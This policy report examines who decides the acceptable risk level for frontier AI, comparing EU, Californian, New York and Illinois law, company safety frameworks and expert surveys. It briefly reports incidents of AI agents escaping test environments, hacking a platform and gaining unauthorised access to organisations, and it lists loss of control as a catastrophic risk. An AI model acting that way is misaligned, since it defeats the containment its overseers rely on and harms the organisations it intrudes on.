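# Government setting, approval or ratification of acceptable risk levels for frontier AI

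## What is a risk tolerance, and what would it mean for a government to set one?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. They can write, program and reason about almost any subject, and a handful of companies build them. Those companies and many governments worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack, or act outside its developer's control. Safeguards reduce these risks but do not eliminate them, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. At present the developer decides. Several proposals would give the government part or all of that decision.

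The size of that part is easy to misjudge because laws and company documents contain several kinds of limit, most of which are not limits on risk.

### Risk and risk tolerance

Lawmakers need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable", and they usually base it on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, a cyberattack or serious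 crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. The definition excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, however large the total.

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this definition to AI, taking it from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product safety standards.

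A risk tolerance is the highest likelihood that a decision-maker will accept for a harm of a stated severity, such as "at most one chance in 10,000 a year of an accident that kills 50 people". It must specify the likelihood, the period and the size of the harm. Many writers on AI call this a "risk threshold". The EU's code of practice for AI developers uses a different term, "systemic risk acceptance criteria", for the tests a company uses to decide whether its model's risks are acceptable. Such a test may include a tolerance, or it may consist entirely of statements about what the model can do.

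Multiplying likelihood by severity combines them into a single measure, expected harm, which is the average harm per year over many imagined years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm from deliberate misuse as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a successful attempt. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a certain attack, each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 60 people. The chance of an attack succeeding is then about 1% a year, and the expected harm is 0.6 deaths a year.

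### Why a severity definition is not a tolerance

Developer A is the company that accepts this situation. Developer B has an equally capable model but checks its customers and blocks more requests, so only 10 people a year get as far as trying, each with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. B's yearly chance of the same 60 deaths is 0.001%, and its expected harm is 0.0006 deaths a year, a thousandth of A's. Over ten years, the chance of the disaster is nearly 10% for A and about 0.01% for B.

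Both developers face the same legal definition, and it gives no reason to prefer B. Sixty deaths is more than 50, so each model could cause an event of catastrophic size. "More than 50 deaths" defines how severe a harm must be for the law to apply, but not how likely that harm may be. The only words about likelihood are "foreseeable and material", with no figure attached. A court might someday hold that one chance in 100,000 is too small to be material, which would put B's risk outside the statute but would not settle whether A may go on accepting a 1% risk.

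Legislators can change the severity line without changing the risk tolerance. An early draft of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, set the line at 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly analysis, and the enacted text sets it at 50. Lowering the line widened the set of events that developers must plan for, but did not change how much risk of such an event they may take.

Expected harm is also an incomplete measure. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 600,000 people gives 0.6 expected deaths a year, the same as A, yet few people would regard the two as equally acceptable. A tolerance therefore has to state the likelihood for a given severity, and a decision-maker who cares about very large disasters will want tolerances for more than one severity.

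### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Developers mostly work with a different sort of limit, the capability threshold, which is a model ability that triggers extra safeguards. For example, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen may pose an unacceptable risk unless the developer adds protections. Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in company safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The Forum's explanation is that developers can test what a model does, but have no accident record or reliable method from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

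A compute threshold is cruder still, since it depends only on the amount of arithmetic used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026), a tenth of the American bill's figure. Compute is useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it tends to rise with ability and a regulator can know it early. But neither figure is an estimate of danger, so either threshold would miss a small, efficient model with a dangerous skill and include a large harmless one.

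Developers A and B have equally capable models that would cross any capability threshold together, yet one model carries a thousand times the other's risk. As Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, and the estimate itself has to be in units of harm and likelihood. Access affects risk, as safeguards do. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 when the public uses a model through the developer's own servers. For a model of the same ability, the factor falls below 1 when the developer restricts access to trusted customers, and it can exceed 1 when anyone may download the model and remove its safeguards.

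The two kinds of limit can work together. A developer or regulator could first set a risk tolerance, then estimate the capability at which a model would breach it, and use that capability as the trigger for safeguards. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree, with a mean of 0.70 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), while those in the private sector were close to neutral on average, at −0.08.

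A tolerance can also be set for marginal risk, which is the increase that a model causes over some baseline, such as a world without AI or the models already on sale. If attackers without AI would have caused 0.4 expected deaths a year, A's marginal risk is 0.2, not 0.6. This measure is reasonable when the baseline is fixed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use different baselines and that some of these move, including the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If each release added a tenth to the risk of the one before it, every increase would look small, but after ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times its starting level. A government that set a tolerance for marginal risk would therefore have to fix the baseline as well, or the total risk it allowed would rise as the industry's models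 became riskier.

### From publication to a number: six forms of state involvement

With these terms in place, proposals for state involvement fall into a rough order, from the lightest touch to the heaviest.

| Form | Who chooses the level | Who answers if the level proves too lax |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring publication | The developer | The developer |
| Setting minimum contents | The developer, who must cover the topics the state lists | The developer; the state only for gaps in its list |
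| Approving a developer's level | The developer proposes, an agency consents | Both |
| Ratifying industry levels | Developers as a group, then the state adopts their choice | The state; no single developer |
| Setting a level in words | The legislature picks the phrase; agencies, assessors or courts decide what it allows | Mainly whoever applied the phrase |
| Setting a number | The state | The state for the number; the developer for staying within it |

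Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues opposed, on average, having either companies or governments set thresholds alone. The statement that companies alone should set them had the lowest support of all 98 on the questionnaire, with a mean of −1.43. The experts rejected the same statement about governments much less strongly, with a mean of −0.42. The questions covered every kind of threshold, so the answers are only a loose guide to opinion on tolerances.

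**Requiring publication.** California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It penalizes developers for breaching the statute's own duties, such as by departing from the framework or making false statements about it. Developer A could publish its 1% figure, or give no likelihood, and still comply.

**Setting minimum contents.** The state specifies what a developer's safety framework must cover, and the developer decides what to put in it. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), for instance, requires companies that sign it to describe and justify their acceptance criteria. Some developers would probably choose a lower figure to avoid having to justify 1% to a regulator, but A still decides the level if it is willing to make that argument.

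If an agency has to approve the risk level a developer proposes, it can refuse, so it shares responsibility for the levels it approves. How far its approval would help a developer in court is a separate legal question. Two developers might win approval for different levels unless the agency insisted on equal treatment, and after a few approvals, later applicants would all cite the most permissive one.

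Approving a risk level is different from approving a model. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would require the largest developers to win approval before release by showing that their systems meet a defined risk tolerance. Developers could not negotiate the standard, so the state would be setting the level, even though the proposal uses the word "approval".

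**Ratifying industry levels** means the state makes official what developers already do. The EU has had a legal route to something like this. The AI Act text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* page allows the European Commission to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the Union, but the page prints older and amended wording together, so the power may no longer exist. Even if it does, approving today's code would not set a risk level, because each signatory writes its own criteria.

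Ratification also requires a common practice among companies. Anterola and colleagues compared cyberattack thresholds and found that OpenAI's "High" level and Google DeepMind's single level described roughly the same harm. OpenAI's "Critical" level had no counterpart elsewhere, and Anthropic had dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without ever settling a threshold. They then tried to convert the companies' wording into expected annual harm, which would be closer to a tolerance that a state could adopt. They did this for cyberattacks using parameter values they describe as illustrative, but judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure. A government that ratified current company practice would mostly be adopting capability thresholds, and the tolerated likelihood would stay as vague as before.

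**Setting a level in words.** A law might forbid "unreasonable risk" or require that benefits exceed risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, which takes the second approach, safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, calls this the benchmark for independent verification organisations, private assessors that the Commerce Department would license to judge the largest developers' safeguards.

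A test of this kind lets the tolerated likelihood rise with the benefits. A's 1% could pass if its model seemed likely to save many lives, and B's 0.001% could in principle fail if its model were nearly useless. Congress would therefore choose the wording of the test, and assessors and officials would choose the tolerated level in each case. Under the bill, a verifier loses its licence if models it has verified fall short, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The bill also directs an official to set minimum contents for safety frameworks and leaves developers to identify their own risk thresholds, so a single law can combine several of the forms in the table.

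A government can set a risk tolerance as a number by publicly stating the likelihood of harm it accepts. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a think-tank report on nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, found that government agencies in those industries commonly define acceptable risk and that companies must show their products meet it. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the modelling, and regulators compare the result with a tolerance fixed beforehand. A developer would answer for a careless or dishonest estimate. If the estimate was sound and an accident happened anyway, the government would answer to the public for having permitted that level of risk.

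*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that choosing an acceptable failure rate is a value judgement, so a public authority has to do it, and engineers and self-certifying companies cannot. It adds that no major jurisdiction has yet done so for high-risk AI. Aviation regulators could draw on accident records and some existing sense of what risk passengers would accept. A government choosing a figure for AI would have neither and would have to build agreement from scratch.

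## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable today?

Developers decide how much risk is acceptable, both in the European Union and in the American states that have passed laws on frontier AI. These laws require developers to explain their decisions, and the EU also gives officials strong powers over models they consider dangerous. But none of the laws sets a maximum level of risk. The EU's rules go furthest, so they are the best guide to how much of the decision current law leaves to companies.

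### The European duty and the Code

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market. Systemic risks come with the most advanced capabilities and could harm health, safety or society on a large scale. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. The article does not specify how far mitigation must go.

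A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A provider that does not sign must convince the Commission that its alternative is adequate. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

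### How a signatory sets its own limit

The first four commitments of that chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, govern the decision on risk.

Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a safety framework that describes and justifies its acceptance criteria. Under Commitment 2, it lists each model's systemic risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation of people. Commitment 3 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, either in numbers or in words such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

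Under Commitment 4, the signatory decides how much risk it will accept, but Measure 4.1 prescribes the form of the limit. For each compulsory risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached. The tiers may also include risk estimates. For other risks, the signatory may use a different kind of test if tiers are unsuitable.

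Suppose a developer defines two risk tiers for biological weapons. A model reaches the lower tier if it helps a trained biologist work faster, and the upper tier if it lets a novice do work that normally requires a trained biologist. Its new model reaches only the lower tier, so the developer calls the risk acceptable as long as it filters dangerous requests. The developer must then justify how using the tiers this way keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable, and must include a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability, the model improves after testing or someone gets round the filter.

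The Code therefore requires a signatory to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but not to set a maximum. The chapter also does not define "acceptable", even though that is what the signatory has to justify. A developer can defend its tiers by appealing to its own view of what is acceptable, which is circular unless it uses an outside standard.

Signatories' discretion has some limits. Their frameworks must be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could object to one that falls well short of what other companies do. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defining criteria in advance is another safeguard, because it prevents a signatory from flexibly adjusting its risk tolerance when a release approaches.

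Measure 1.3 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows a signatory to update its safety framework as appropriate, with a log of what changed and why. A developer that expects its next model to cross a risk tier can therefore loosen the tier first, provided that it gives the AI Office its reasons. The "state-of-the-art" requirement might prevent this, but it would be a weak obstacle if competitors had loosened their tiers too.

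Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable under the criteria. If it has not, it must take steps such as withholding the model or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. The rule is not strict, because the signatory writes the criteria and applies them itself.

### What reaches the AI Office

The AI Office sees much of this reasoning, but it may receive the most important part, the acceptance criteria, only about a week before a model's release. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

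The Model Report, which applies the criteria to a particular model, is due by the time the model goes on the market. It contains the safety margins, a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can provide an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Signatories must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

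Once a company has filed its report, it can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to respond or consent. The public sees less than officials do, because signatories have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only as necessary.

Signatories must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10 and serious harm to health or property within 15. These serious-incident reports could show that a criterion was too lax, but only after something has gone wrong.

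### What the Commission can do about a lax criterion

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties. The powers apply to providers and their models, but they do not allow the Commission to rewrite a company's criteria. If officials thought a criterion too permissive, they would have to seek a change indirectly.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to hand over documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

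The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. The same clause oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission can demand mitigation only after it has carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, on the sole condition that this is necessary and appropriate.

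Under a milder option in Article 93, a provider in talks with the AI Office can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If a provider volunteered a maximum likelihood of harm as one of those commitments, the Commission would in effect approve that risk level by making it binding. This is the closest that current EU law comes to approving a developer's risk level.

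Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take the provider's Code commitments into account when it sets the amount, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission could also act on the Code. Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board to monitor whether codes of practice achieve their objectives. The safety chapter's drafters recommended a regular review, for example every two years. A revised Code could prescribe a likelihood, or at least require signatories to state one. This would affect every signatory at once, but companies could still choose not to sign.

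### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026 the European Commission had requested information from AI providers but had not imposed any measures on them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded companies that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases.

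Regnier was responding to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of testing environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information. A spokesperson said the new questions concerned the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

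The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), but a spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The reported questions concern containment and what the companies did afterwards. They may extend to the acceptance criteria through the companies' risk assessments, but no one has publicly challenged a criterion as too lax.

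These cases may also show whether the law covers unreleased models. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during testing. If their doubts are right, a signatory's promise to apply its criteria during development may have little legal force.

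The Commission also has limited means to check a company's risk estimate. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, whereas the Code's safety drafters wanted 100 in the office's safety unit alone. An open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises also complains that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

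### California: follow the rule you wrote

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group, notes. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards when a model reaches them. The developer chooses these thresholds and may change them, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

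Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the Office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

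SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's power to withdraw a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that the law is instead meant to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies verify what the companies claim about those practices. The report treats the law as a first step and notes that California still has basic choices to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

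If a framework describes a threshold only as "significant help with a biological weapon", no official can tell whether a model has crossed it. More detail would make the developer's limit easier to check, but verifying that a company's estimate of a 1% risk is sound does not settle whether 1% is too high.

### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to putting a limit in law. The first version of its RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill set the risk level in words, prohibiting a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

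Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that it be amended, and the amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed the ban. The change brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The new frontier* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California's legislature had passed its own ban on unreasonable risk in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, describes SB 1047 as a prior version of SB 53. Legislators in both states voted for a limit on risk, but the resulting laws rely on published frameworks instead.

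RAISE still adds to the Californian model by creating an office to oversee developers and requiring them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. No other American jurisdiction has such a requirement (Dunne, 2026). An outside audit makes it more likely that someone will notice when a company ignores its own framework. To fault the framework itself, though, an auditor would need a standard of acceptable risk, and the definitions and core obligations that Illinois shares with the other two states do not set one.

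Bills before Congress could displace some of these state laws.

### What Anthropic changed by itself

A company can make substantial changes to its safety framework alone. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the cyberattack category from its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Anthropic did not need any government's agreement to drop the commitment, which no government had approved.

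The Code restores part of what Anthropic removed from its policy. As a signatory, Anthropic may not proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, which is close to a duty to pause. The Code also requires signatories to cover cyberattack risk, so the framework that Anthropic files with the AI Office needs tiers for it, whatever Anthropic's own policy contains. But Anthropic writes those tiers and judges when a model has reached them. In California, a company whose policy serves as its SB 53 framework could lawfully make the same changes by publishing the new version and its reasons.

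On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which concerns how much AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

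Anthropic seems to have read its own rule fairly cautiously, since it could have waited for firmer evidence. But the company both wrote the threshold and decided when it had been met. The finding also gives officials little idea of how much risk Anthropic now accepts, because the threshold is based on the speed of progress and doesn't specify a probability of disaster. Under the Code, a developer that reaches its highest tier must define a higher one, and the developer again chooses where to set it.

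### A permissive rule, faithfully followed

In the earlier example, Developer A's model carries a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people. If A published a framework accepting that risk, tested its model honestly and stayed within the limit, California's attorney general would have nothing to charge it with. The same should hold in New York once RAISE takes effect. In Illinois, an auditor could confirm that A had followed its framework.

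Developer B's yearly risk is one in 100,000. If B had published a limit of one in 200,000, it would be in breach of its own framework and could owe California up to $1 million, while Developer A would owe nothing. A law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Fear of bad publicity discourages this, since few companies would want to publish A's figure, but a company can avoid the embarrassment by describing its thresholds only in terms of capabilities.

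Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reads SB 53 more generously, arguing that its catastrophic risk standard creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. That is true of the duties to publish, report and follow a framework. It is hard to see how they could evaluate the level of risk a developer accepts, because SB 53 has no provision that a developer would violate by accepting too much. A victim's lawsuit after a disaster would raise different questions.

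A's legal position would be less secure in the EU. Article 55 requires it to mitigate systemic risk whether or not it signs the Code, and Measure 4.1 requires "appropriate" tiers and a justification for them. The Commission could argue that nothing adequately justifies a 1% yearly chance of 60 deaths. A would answer that the Code lets signatories choose their own criteria, that the Commission itself found the Code adequate, and that it had followed every step. That answer would help A somewhat, because a fine requires intent or negligence. No court has yet considered either argument.

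A would have been better off not giving a number. If it had rated the same risk "unlikely" and relied on capability tiers, the AI Office would have had to produce its own estimate before it could show that the risk was high. If the Commission fined a developer for accepting too much risk, it would have to explain why the risk was too high, and other developers would read that explanation as the EU's first official limit.

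## Why move the decision from developers to the state, and why not?

OpenAI and many of its critics agree that elected governments should make the rules for frontier AI. They disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a developer from taking a risk the developer considers acceptable.

### What each side wants

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked that any federal law empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards. They argue mainly from distrust of the companies, which they accuse of releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. They also want compulsory independent evaluations and oppose replacing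 strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

The signatories did not propose a level of risk or say whether a safety standard should contain one. Congress could give them what they asked for by requiring particular tests and safeguards, without stating what probability of disaster is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for a federal law, starts from the similar principle that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed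 its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Developers would also have to explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed", so they would still choose their own risk tolerance.

Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, is a critical markup of OpenAI's blueprint. Khan argues that a government that merely ratified companies' proposals would not be acting in the spirit of democracy, and that it would need its own capacity to make policy. Khan's main practical objection is that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate, and that the deadline rule lets models through just when the evaluator is overloaded. Khan does credit OpenAI's design with avoiding a single government censor standing between a company and its release.

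Developers disagree on this. According to Khan, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail the tests.

### Consent and other people's losses

Developer A, from the earlier example, accepts a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people. Few of the 60 would be its shareholders or customers, and nobody asked them whether they accept the risk. A worker can demand higher pay for a dangerous job, but nobody can opt out of an epidemic that a stranger started with a chatbot's help.

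An elected government would not get each person's consent either. Its citizens could vote on who decides, but people in other countries could not, even though an American limit would determine how much risk American models pose to Kenyans too. A strict limit would also harm some people, such as patients waiting for a drug that a delayed model would have helped to discover. Supporters of a public decision can reply that legislatures exist to make such trade-offs between strangers.

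Developers also have a financial reason to accept more risk than the public would, because they collect the revenue while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose $2 million a year of safeguards would cut Developer A's expected deaths from 0.6 a year to 0.0006, the same as Developer B's. If society values a life at $10 million, the safeguards would prevent about $6 million of harm a year, so they are worth buying. But if A would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the safeguards would save A about $0.6 million a year, and buying them would leave it about $1.4 million a year worse off.

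This argument is weaker for the largest disasters, since a company's executives could die in a global pandemic like anyone else. But they also stand to gain far more than most people if nothing goes wrong, so they may still accept a risk that the public would refuse.

### Limits that move, and limits that differ

A company can easily keep to a risk limit while its models are far below it. Once it has paid to train a model that exceeds the limit, every month of delay costs revenue and helps competitors, so the pressure to loosen the limit is greatest when the limit matters.

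Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It dropped its pause commitment, though no one has shown that it did so to release a particular model, and it later interpreted its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress fairly cautiously.

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in 2024 gave the second-highest support, out of 98 statements, to "The process of setting thresholds can be influenced by conflicts of interest" (a mean of 1.54 out of a possible 2). They also tended to agree that companies may downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44). Giving the state control of the limit would deal with the first problem but could worsen the second, because a developer that cannot change the limit can still understate the risk.

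Governments also loosen risk limits under pressure. New York removed its ban on unreasonable risk before any developer had to obey it. But governments usually have to make such changes in public. As Khan notes, a US agency that revises a binding rule must give notice, invite comments and provide a reasoned basis for each change.

Even if every developer kept to its own limit, the public would face the combined risk. Suppose nine developers accept B's yearly chance of 0.001% and one accepts A's 1%. The chance of an attack succeeding somewhere is about 1.01% a year, and A accounts for 99% of it. More caution from the other nine would barely reduce the total, and they may already be losing customers who dislike having their requests blocked. A common limit would prevent A from attracting those customers by accepting more risk. The limit would also have to account for the number of developers,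 since ten that each accepted A's risk would together create a yearly chance of nearly 10%.

### The state's own stake

A national limit binds only the companies that a government can reach, and governments compete with one another. They want powerful models for their armed forces and economies, so a government might well choose a laxer limit than a cautious developer would. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. OpenAI lists geopolitical considerations among the factors that should inform public decisions about the pace of AI.

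The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) provides some evidence of how much risk security officials would tolerate. It surveyed 111 national security specialists, most of whom answered before the summer's incidents became public. Two in five thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050. Respondents also gave the highest risk they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit.

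The result suggests that people with government experience do not think leadership justifies every risk, but that their personal limits have little effect on policy. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, quotes one respondent who expected that "safety will likely continue to occupy a back seat". Other respondents doubted that officials have the expertise to judge AI risks without depending on industry.

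Supporters of a public limit can reply that developers are in the same race and do not have to face voters. A state also bears losses that a company can ignore, because the people who die would be its own citizens. Congress could reduce the state's conflict of interest by giving the decision to an agency with no military role and no duty to promote industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be a poor fit because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes industry.

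### Would a fixed level go out of date?

Developers release new models every few months, and legislatures work much more slowly. This is a serious objection to limits on compute or capability, because a rule that lists today's dangerous skills may miss next year's. A risk tolerance should last longer, because a limit such as one chance in 10,000 a year of an accident killing 50 people doesn't depend on which model causes the accident.

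Some experts made a similar distinction at a November 2024 meeting summarised by the OECD (2025). They said that how much risk to tolerate is a normative question, while researchers can assess the level of risk empirically. On this view, a legislature could set the tolerance and let an agency keep revising the tests.

A risk tolerance might still need to change if the benefits of AI grew, since a society that relied on AI for medicine might accept more risk to keep it. OpenAI wants institutions that can update their standards as evidence comes in. But the formal process that makes a public limit hard to loosen also makes it slow to tighten, and an agency that could revise its rules more freely would be more open to influence from the companies it regulates.

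### Liability and competition instead

Governments could instead let developers choose their own risk levels and make them pay for any harm. In the safeguards example, a company that had to pay the full $6 million of expected harm would buy the $2 million safeguards without being told to. The government would not have to set a risk tolerance, and developers would have a reason to use what they know about their own models, which they know best. OpenAI's blueprint would keep some of this incentive, since it rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms.

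Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 600,000 people is an expected harm of $6 million a year. But a developer worth $500 billion could pay only a twelfth of the $6 trillion in damages before going bankrupt, so it has reason to treat the risk as if it cost only $500,000 a year. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters. Victims of an attack would also have to prove that the attacker relied on a particular model, and Khan points out that a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe.

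Competition has a different weakness. A bank might well pay more for a model that keeps its data safe, but it has little reason to pay more to stop a stranger from building a weapon. It also cannot easily tell A's 1% risk from B's 0.001%. Published evaluations, which OpenAI's plan would require, could help investors and journalists embarrass the laxer company. That may be enough to improve ordinary safety practices, but it is a weak defence against a rare catastrophe.

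Governments could still use liability alongside a public limit. The limit could cover disasters that no company could pay for, while lawsuits dealt with smaller harms.

### Who experts think should decide

The 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, a collaboration between researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, is the most direct evidence of expert opinion. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Between 126 and 128 responded to each of five statements about who should set thresholds. The researchers plotted the percentages only as bars on a chart, but they gave average scores:

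| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
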